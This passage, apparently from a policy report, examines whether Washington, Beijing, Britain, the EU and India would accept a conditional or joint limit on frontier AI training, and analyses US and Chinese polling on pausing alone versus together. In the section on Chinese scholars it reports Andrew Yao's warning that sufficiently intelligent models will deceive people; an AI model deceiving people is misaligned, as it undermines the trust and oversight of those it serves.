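In the weeks after the summit, neither government turned the announcements into public rules. They had not explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The United States and China did not let their continuing dispute over technology end the talks. China said the new chip rules violated the presidents' understandings and threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended its suspension of export restrictions on gallium and other minerals used in chips. Around the start of December, US government departments warned companies about new Chinese regulations, and Beijing accused Washington of double standards, according to Sky News Arabia. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which would be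 their fourth meeting of the year. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

### Would Washington join if China did?

The answer depends partly on which of the stated objections would remain if China agreed to stop and inspectors could confirm that it had stopped.

| Objection | Who raised it | Would it remain if China verifiably stopped too? |
|---|---|---|
| China would overtake the United States | Vance, Trump | No |
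| American companies need better models to defend against Chinese ones | Bessent | Partly, because existing models could still carry out attacks |
| Rules could destroy trillions of dollars of value | Trump | Yes, if the limit was strict |
| International bodies must not control American AI | Kratsios, Trump | Only if the agreement gave such a body control |

The government's clearest position is its opposition to international control. Officials rejected it in the Action Plan, at the UN in two successive years, in New Delhi and in Shenzhen, and the United States voted against a UN panel that had no power over anyone. A treaty that set up a strong international agency would face this objection whether or not China had joined. The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues partly avoids the objection by putting the United States and China in charge. But it would also let a Chinese inspector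 block a training run in California, which an administration that rejects the UN's advice is unlikely to accept.

Trump also opposes a slowdown now. He promised not to put on the brakes, making no exception for a case where China slowed down too, and he worries about losing value as well as leadership. His November remarks on moderate joint regulations soften this position but don't reverse it. Such regulations might include testing or incident reports, but neither would stop a company from training a more powerful model.

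There is weaker evidence that Washington objects only to moving before China. The best support comes from Vance's answer in May 2025, when the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI. If that was his only worry, a pause that took effect only once China's participation was verified would address it. But he was explaining the danger of pausing alone, and he did not promise that the United States would join a shared pause.

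Bessent and Trump both say that the United States is ahead, and Trump says it leads "by a lot". A joint halt would keep that gap fixed, as in Gan's model, so a president who believed the American lead was large, and who could verify that China had stopped, might see a halt as a way to lock in an advantage. Bessent and Trump came close to making this additional argument for a joint halt, but neither did.

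Trump has not publicly said what the United States and China would stop doing under "joint guardrails", how each would check the other, or that the American limit would begin when China's did. An offer of a conditional pause would need all three terms, so Beijing has no such American proposal to accept or refuse.

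## How China and other governments have responded

China has not publicly offered a conditional pause either. Since 2023, its leaders have called for human control of AI and international rules under the United Nations. In their main statements, they have not proposed any limit on training, even one that depends on the United States joining.

The table classifies four governments' responses to the idea of an international limit on training. The labels are based on the governments' main public statements, and individual ministers may have said more.

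| Government | Response | Statement behind the label |
|---|---|---|
| China | Silence on a limit, support for UN-led rules | In September 2026 Xi Jinping said China and the United States were responsible for keeping AI under human control |
| United Kingdom | Refusal so far | In December 2025 the technology department answered a call for binding rules by pointing to existing ones |
| European Union | Silence on a limit, support for testing and oversight | In September 2026 the European Commission signed the Call for Control, which contains no cap |
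| India | Refusal of restraint as a general approach | In November 2025 the government put responsible innovation ahead of "cautionary restraint" |

None of the four has earned the label "support if others join", the position that a joining trigger is designed for.

### What China has asked for

Xi announced China's first international plan for AI on 18 October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its controls on chip sales to China. In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs warned of "unpredictable risks" and gave development and security equal weight. It proposed testing AI systems according to their level of risk and supported UN talks on an international institution to govern AI.

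China also said that every country, whatever its size or political system, has an equal right to develop AI. IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) quotes China's objection to "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". Beijing has repeated this complaint about American policy ever since.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes AI as an international public good that brings unprecedented risks. Two months later, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu asked for "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits" in governing AI, according to the ministry. The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues fits poorly with that principle because the United States and China would govern everyone else. Beijing might still like the draft, since it would give China a veto.

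On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its aims include international cooperation and the "sound and orderly development of AI", according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). At his regular press conference the next day, the foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian named Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founding members and said China wanted the members to coordinate their development strategies, rules and technical standards. A member could pursue all these aims without limiting the AI models its companies train.

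Xi opened a conference in the city the next day with a warning about losing control of AI. He also told countries not to overstretch the idea of national security (ul Khaliq, 2026, *China’s Xi calls for ‘secure, controllable’ AI as competition with US grows*) and promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes. Chinese ministries published a plan at the same conference to improve access to data and computing power (Shanghai government, 2026, *China to step up global cooperation on AI*). Beijing was planning for growth, though it could expand computing now and still accept a joint cap later.

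Xi repeated the theme during his visit to Washington in September. Estado de Minas' *Xi Jinping afirma que EUA e China têm responsabilidade* (2026) reports his view that the two countries have a responsibility to develop AI under human control. Human control is a vague standard. It could justify stopping a training run that nobody knows how to supervise, but a company could also claim to meet it by having engineers watch the largest run to date.

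### Has China accepted or rejected a conditional limit?

The closest statement to an offer came from Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, who told the Security Council in July 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". This resembles a danger trigger, but he didn't say who would press the button or whether China would press it if the United States did. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries" and offered to discuss robust rules at the UN, but he didn't propose a limit that either side could accept.

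China came closest to a rejection in September 2026, after Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay. He also asked Washington for chip controls and a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook".

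A day later, Guo was milder. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to "promptly strengthen safeguards" to keep AI under control, and said no country or company could solve the problem alone. China had therefore rejected a slowdown tied to chip controls that would keep it behind, but not an equal limit on both countries, which Washington has never proposed.

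China's record elsewhere suggests it might oppose a training cap, because a cap would restrict the development of AI and not just its use. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, similarly cover services offered to the Chinese public but exempt systems that a company develops and does not offer to the public.

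China has long refused to join nuclear arms reduction talks with the United States and Russia while their arsenals are so much larger than its own. In 2025 its foreign ministry called the idea neither reasonable nor realistic. China may also be unwilling to negotiate on AI, where a joint halt would keep it in second place. But it already has enough warheads to deter an attack, whereas it might have no defence against an American superintelligence.

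### What Beijing may want

On a hopeful reading, China's leaders fear losing control of AI and would accept a serious deal. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects nine years of statements that support this view. In July 2026, for example, Xi asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems "to forestall loss of control". A month earlier, Premier Li Qiang had warned that humanity could lose control if governments delayed regulation, according to the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). In August a foreign ministry official said in a speech, which the ministry published, that "when security is not guaranteed, there will not be any development".

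MIRI campaigns for a halt and chose quotations that help its case. The quotations show that Chinese leaders talk about the danger often and at the highest level, but they contain much less about what China would give up.

*AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a comment article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, takes the opposite view. It describes Beijing as content to claim the moral high ground "while conceding nothing on capability". In this view, talk of safety and equal rights wins China support in poorer countries and makes American chip controls look selfish, while Chinese companies keep catching up. The new organisation in Shanghai suits that purpose well, but it would also suit a government that sincerely wanted global rules.

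A third possibility is that Beijing wants safety but doesn't trust the people offering it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that each country wants to stop the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. If Washington wants China's help on safety while restricting its computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, made a similar argument in a September article, writing that some countries invoke national security to keep others from advanced technology. He also called for faster work on a system to manage AI's risks.

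#### Chinese scholars

Several senior Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 pause letter. He told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and in April 2026 he said on a panel with Senator Sanders that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. Andrew Yao, who won computing's Turing Award, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wants the United States and China to rebuild trust so they can address existential risks together.

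Others worry as much about too many rules as too few. A commentator on the website of a Fudan University research centre warns against focusing only on risk and stifling innovation with restrictions, and also against rushing development and leaving governance for later. This is close to the official line that development and security matter equally.

Zeng and Yao are among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China presents as its counterpart to the American and British safety institutes, so they have some standing with the government. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the association mainly represented China abroad and did not appear set up to test frontier models itself. Under a treaty with a danger trigger, China would need an institute that could do this testing.

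All three readings fit the public record. Xi could easily narrow them down by saying that China would stop training above a stated level on the day the United States verifiably did the same. In the earlier worked example, that promise could not leave China worse off if it preferred a joint halt to a race and trusted the checks. His not having made it is weak evidence against the hopeful reading, but Trump hasn't made the offer either, and each may be waiting to see what he can get in return.

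### Would Chinese regulators enforce a treaty?

Even if the Chinese government signed a treaty in good faith, it would still have to control its own companies. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from Miotti's campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. National regulators would license AI development and could shut down training runs or dissolve companies. The plan calls for these regulators to be adequately independent of political decisions.

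Critics object that China has no such regulators and isn't trying to create any. Its agencies answer to the Communist Party. In November 2020, for example, Chinese authorities halted the record share sale of the finance company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, soon after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulation. If the leadership decided that a laboratory mattered more than the treaty, the laboratory's regulator could not object.

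Local officials gain from growth and prestige, so they might warn a leading AI laboratory in their city about inspections or accept its false reports. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories. Beijing made progress only after it sent its own inspection teams. A laboratory could also evade the cap without officials' help, for instance by training parts of a model in separate runs below the threshold and combining them afterwards.

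The best reply is that a treaty needs competent regulators and outside checks more than it needs independent regulators. International inspectors already visit Chinese civil nuclear sites, working with agencies inside Party-led ministries. Party committees inside companies might help if Beijing told them to enforce the cap. MIRI's drafts depend less on national regulators than *A Narrow Path* does, because foreign inspectors would monitor the chips.

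China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining provides evidence both for and against its ability to enforce limits on AI development. Miners, like AI developers, run large halls of specialised chips. Beijing closed the visible halls within weeks, which few democracies could have done. Cambridge University researchers estimated that China's share of world mining fell to roughly zero that summer, then returned to more than 20 percent by September as miners worked in secret. A training cap would be somewhat easier to enforce than the mining ban, because a frontier run needs many chips working together, while miners can scatter their machines.

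A regulator's independence also matters less if Beijing itself orders the cheating, which is the main fear in Washington. No domestic regulator could prevent that. An American regulator could not easily resist a president who wanted a secret project either, so China would have reason to insist on its own inspectors.

### The United Kingdom

A week before the 2023 Bletchley summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said his government's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand.

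Britain's Labour government, elected in July 2024, promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. That December, more than 100 parliamentarians backed a ControlAI campaign for binding regulation. One of them, the former minister Zac Goldsmith, wanted Britain to champion an international agreement to prevent superintelligence until people knew how to contain it. The technology department replied that AI was already regulated by various rules and that its position had not changed.

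The department rejected the request for urgency more than the idea of a treaty. Its answer concerned British law, and it doesn't show whether ministers would sign a cap that took effect only once the United States and China joined. Britain would have a practical reason to prefer such a cap, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and a cap that bound Britain alone could push the company's most advanced work to California.

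Britain's reasons for refusing to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025 also differed from the American ones. A government spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. A stronger agreement could meet that objection. But Britain also did not join the September 2026 Call, which asked for more specific measures.

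### The European Union

The EU has adopted binding rules without waiting for other countries to do the same. Under its AI Act, a company whose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train must assess and reduce the model's serious risks, report major incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market.

These powers cover what companies sell in Europe. If an American company trained a dangerous model in Texas, the Commission could keep it off the European market but couldn't stop the training. A French company may also train a model of any size if it meets its duties. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed even these binding rules on such models and argued for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect young European AI companies.

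European leaders have taken the danger seriously in public. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted a warning that AI could cause human extinction and proposed a global panel of experts to advise governments. Earlier that year, after the pause letter, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act shared some of its concerns. They asked for a world summit on principles for governing AI but did not ask for a pause.

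The Commission's signature on the Call for Control in 2026 follows the same pattern. The EU has shown that it will regulate before its rivals do when companies can comply and keep building. It hasn't said whether it would accept a halt before the United States and China do, or only together with them.

### India

In April 2023, a week after the pause letter appeared, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told parliament that the government wasn't considering a law to regulate the growth of AI. The government's November 2025 guidelines include the principle "innovation over restraint", which gives responsible innovation priority over caution, other things being equal. These positions make India an unlikely early signatory, although neither addresses a treaty that would also bind the great powers.

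The Tribune's article also notes that India has consistently argued that AI governance must not freeze the capability gap between countries, a concern that would remain even if the United States and China joined. India has not joined China's new organisation or the September Call.

India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for a similar reason, objecting that it set different rules for the five recognised nuclear powers. An AI cap would set the same limit for every member, but under the MIRI drafts American and Chinese companies could keep using the large models they had already trained, while Indian companies could not build equivalent ones. To win India's support, the United States and China would probably have to share access to those models.

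## What the public says about pausing alone and pausing together

Neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to stop training if the other does, and pollsters have hardly asked the public about such an offer either. Most AI polls ask something simpler, and campaigners and politicians often quote the answers as if they settled the harder question. Four questions are easy to confuse:

- Should AI development slow down?
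- Should your country pause even if its rivals don't?
- Should it pause if its rivals verifiably do the same?
- Should it sign a treaty that limits AI in every member country?

An American could consistently want slower AI progress, oppose stopping alone, accept a joint halt with China, and distrust any treaty that creates an international agency. Knowing that someone wants slower progress therefore isn't enough to infer their views on the other three questions.

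### Whether AI should slow down

AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and Amodei's call for a slowdown. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow".

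That figure is much higher than the 48.9 percent who gave the same answer in a 2023 survey described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), but much of the apparent rise may come from the choice of answers. The 2023 survey also let people say they weren't sure, and 18.6 percent did. Among those who gave an opinion, about 60 percent thought AI was moving too fast.

In the same survey, 71 percent supported government regulation that slows AI down, 22 points more than said AI was moving too fast. Some people evidently backed a slowdown without holding that view. Agree-or-disagree questions tend to exaggerate support because agreeing is easy.

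More people want AI companies to slow down than to stop. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, offered Americans four options for what US AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Another 14 percent preferred the current pace and 5 percent a faster one, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Two weeks earlier, YouGov's survey of 2,051 people for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found more support for slowing down than for stopping.

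A pause gets much more support when it is the only proposal offered. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a survey of 1,509 American adults from 30 July to 4 August 2025, 67 percent favoured a temporary halt to work on AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks" until the country had stronger rules. Only 16 percent opposed it. The Quinnipiac poll came a year later and used different wording, but the most likely reason for the gap is that Verasight offered no milder option. Many people who support a pause would probably settle for a slowdown. Verasight also told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the pause, which gives the idea some authority.

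### Whether to hold back while China races

None of those questions specified what China would do. Quinnipiac's comes closest to asking whether the United States should pause alone, because it concerned only American companies. But some of the 30 percent who chose "stop" may have imagined Chinese companies stopping too, so support for pausing alone could be lower.

Pollsters usually bring China in by asking people to choose between caution and speed:

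- Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* covers a survey of 1,001 registered voters from 12 to 15 December 2025. Eight in ten preferred a careful approach that manages risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.
- Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly. Eighty percent said it should, while 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules.
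- Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) draws on 2,702 registered voters surveyed from 3 to 7 April. A majority wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.
- Public First, a research consultancy, got the opposite result in an undated American poll. Forty-three percent wanted the United States to put staying at the technological frontier first, and 35 percent preferred responsible development even if other countries like China took the lead.

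| Poll | Chose caution | Chose speed or leadership | Did caution mean possibly losing the lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | About 80% | About 20% | No |
| Gallup | 80% | 9% | No, only slower development |
| Change Research | A majority | A minority | Yes |
| Public First | 35% | 43% | Yes |

People favor caution by wide margins when poll questions don't mention a downside. The two polls that mentioned the risk of losing the lead in AI got conflicting results, perhaps because "stricter rules" sounds more concrete than "responsible development", or because opinion changed between them. An American company could follow strict rules and still train larger models, so majority support for rules that might lose the lead doesn't show majority support for stopping while China continues.

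Many Americans want both safety and success against China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81 percent put safety ahead of leading the innovation race, but 69 percent also thought it important to compete with China, Sada El-Balad reports. If Quinnipiac put both questions to everyone, at least half the respondents held both views. CBS News likewise found that a majority wanted slower development and a majority thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A joint pause might suit people who want both better than a race or a lone halt would, but neither poll asked about one.

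### Treaties and trust in China

The clearest treaty result concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025 for *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Respondents weighed arguments for and against each policy before they answered. One opposing argument was that giving up these weapons could help enemies who decided to use them.

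Even so, the University of Maryland reports that 74 percent, down from 81 percent in 2024, wanted the United States to work towards a treaty to ban the development of these weapons and create an international agency to enforce the ban. This is good evidence that Americans, unlike their government, don't reject international control of AI outright. But a ban on one kind of weapon wouldn't affect ordinary chatbots, and working towards a treaty is a smaller commitment than obeying one.

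Support for a joint pause might fall if opponents persuaded people that China would cheat. In a poll from 2024 or earlier by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, 74 percent of Americans did not trust China to keep an AI agreement, and only 4 percent trusted it a great deal. When the New York Times and CBS News asked about a nuclear freeze with the Soviet Union in May 1982, 72 percent of Americans favoured a freeze, but most opposed one that would leave the Soviets stronger or let either side cheat undetected. Poll questions about a joint AI pause should therefore specify whether inspectors could confirm that China had stopped.

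### The missing comparison

No published survey appears to have run the experiment needed to calculate how much support a pause gains when it depends on a rival joining. A pollster would describe the same pause to two random halves of a sample. One half would read that the United States would stop "even if China does not", and the other that it would stop only if China verifiably did too.

America's New Majority Project asked people whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or policies that limit it. It then asked the same people again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for the fastest development rose from 19 to 33 percent, while 50 percent still preferred limits.

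A warning about China getting ahead changed the answers of at least one person in seven, which wasn't enough to overturn the result. The project didn't ask what people would want if China agreed to stop, which could change answers by a different amount. Some respondents may also have guessed which answer was expected after the warning.

An older experiment, reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, randomly assigned Americans to read different messages about an AI arms race, rather than varying the rival's behaviour. Respondents tended to support both more investment in military AI and cooperation with China. Reading about the dangers of an arms race slightly reduced support for that investment. The researchers concluded that anyone warning of those dangers has to explain the trade-off between the two policies.

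*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) also comes close to comparing pausing alone with pausing together. The same respondents rated government regulation that slows AI and "a global ban on data centers" large enough to train AI smarter than humans, which resembles the caps in the treaty drafts. But the ban is both global and stricter than a domestic slowdown, so if people preferred one policy, either difference could be the reason.

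#### Why two separate polls won't do

Existing polls allow only a rough comparison of support for pausing alone and pausing together. Verasight and the University of Maryland surveyed Americans in nearly the same week of 2025. Verasight found 67 percent support for a pause when its question mentioned no other country, and Maryland found 74 percent support for a treaty. The 7-point difference is larger than the combined sampling error of about 4.3 points, but it may not come from international agreement alone, since the two polls asked different questions.

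The 7-point gap between the two polls doesn't show how support differs between pausing alone and pausing together, because almost everything else about the polls differed too. Verasight asked about AI that outperforms humans, while Maryland asked about weapons. Maryland's respondents read arguments first, and Verasight's could say they weren't sure. The two organisations also recruited people differently. Any of these differences could have produced the gap or hidden a much larger one, and a bigger sample wouldn't rule that out.

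A pollster could test this properly at little cost by splitting an ordinary sample of 1,200 people into two random halves, then asking one half about pausing alone and the other about pausing together with rival states. A gap of about 6 points or more between the halves would be unlikely to arise by chance. A third version of the question, about a treaty, would show whether people object to the pause itself or to putting it in an international agreement.

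### Opinion in China

Surveys in China have asked about regulation rather than a pause. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China. The researchers asked "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" on a seven-point scale. Support was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, somewhat lower in Germany and Brazil, and lowest in South Africa and India.

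Respondents also rated packages of possible rules, and even the less popular features scored above the middle of the scale. This shows wide goodwill towards regulation, but since respondents approved of nearly every version, they weren't demanding any particular limit.

The result was even stronger in an earlier Chinese survey published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group. In that survey, 85.3 percent agreed that "AI should be regulated by the Chinese government" and about 6 percent disagreed. China punishes some criticism of the government, so answers to a question that names the government probably reflect more than opinions about AI. Agreement also fits Beijing's existing policy, which regulates AI services heavily while encouraging companies to build better models.

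Fear of AI may not make people want restraint. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) describes a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They may not want an enemy to be the only one with a dangerous technology, but the survey can't establish that. If that is the reason, frightening news about AI could increase support for racing as well as for a treaty.

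### How much weight the answers can bear

People support general proposals more than specific ones. The Jamestown Foundation's article cites two American polls. In November 2022, 82 percent supported government regulation of AI, but in January 2023 only 55 percent wanted a federal agency for AI like the one that regulates medicines. Pausing AI is also a general proposal, and support for it could shrink once people learned that a treaty would close data centres or let a Chinese inspector into California.

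The wording of a poll question can sway answers even if nothing in it is false. In 2023, though, YouGov found that support for a six-month pause varied only from 58 to 61 percent between two versions of its question. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* treated YouGov's version as the supporters' case and so also asked the question from the critics' point of view, a precaution few pollsters take.

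Campaign groups pay for many of the polls that mention China. The AI Policy Institute, which wants a more cautious approach to AI, commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,118 Americans in September 2023. The survey worded the argument that "we" should have superintelligence before China does in five ways, and a majority rejected each version, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. Five questions from one sponsor to one sample are weaker evidence than five independent polls. In the institute's June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans, which TIME reported, 50 percent wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, and 23 percent wanted it to race China. That result doesn't show support for a treaty, because the question was about the United States stopping everyone else.

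Poll results deserve somewhat more trust when they go against the sponsor's apparent interest. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, found that most would rather have measures for deploying AI safely than an outright ban, a result that doesn't help those campaigning for a halt. America's New Majority Project stressed the Chinese threat and still found that half its respondents favoured limits.

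*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers whose jobs AI threatens. More people supported guardrails than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. But people can support both, so comparing the two totals doesn't show which they would give up if they had to choose.

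Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults from 22 to 28 June and found that a third weren't sure whether the United States or China was ahead in AI. People who don't know which country leads can hardly estimate what their own country would lose by pausing. Maryland's method of giving people arguments before asking their opinion deals with this problem, but its results describe what people think after a briefing that most voters will never get.

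Even how much the public cares about beating China is uncertain. In Pew's survey, 43 percent called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, and in AP-NORC's, slightly less than half said the same about competing with China. Quinnipiac's 69 percent probably includes people who gave a milder answer. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* presents leadership as something the public strongly wants. The public seems to care about the race, but less than officials who describe it as a matter of survival.

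Respondents give up nothing by supporting a pause, and this is the hardest weakness in the polls to fix. Gallup and Quinnipiac mention slower development, but only in the abstract. A cap at 10²⁴ FLOP could mean no better chatbots for years and heavy losses for pension funds that own AI shares. Most people in the AP-NORC survey also thought it highly important to grow the economy. A pollster could test how firm the support is by mentioning such losses in the question, as the 1982 nuclear poll mentioned Soviet strength.

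### Party, age and country

Democrats are usually more cautious about AI than Republicans, but the size of the gap depends on the question. In the AP-NORC survey, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, a gap far larger than the sampling error for the two groups. Republicans were more likely to consider competition with China highly important. Gallup found a smaller gap on keeping safety rules, which 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans supported.

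The partisan gap nearly disappeared on Maryland's weapons treaty, which 77 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans favoured. Republicans may object mainly to slowing down alone, and a treaty would bind rivals too. It is equally possible that they dislike autonomous weapons, or that reading the same arguments brought the parties together. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that changed only China's behaviour.

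Adults under 30 were more worried about the pace of AI than those over 60 in the AP-NORC survey, and voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to want a slower approach in the Fox News poll. Young people also seem somewhat more willing to trust China. In the America's New Majority Project poll, 16 percent of Generation Z had a great deal of trust that China would keep an AI agreement, four times the national figure.

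Differences between countries are harder to confirm, because few surveys ask the same question in several countries. India's low ranking in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* matches its government's preference for innovation over restraint, but it comes from one survey about regulation in general. Chinese and American respondents both ranked near the top. It is still unknown whether either public would accept a halt that also bound the other.
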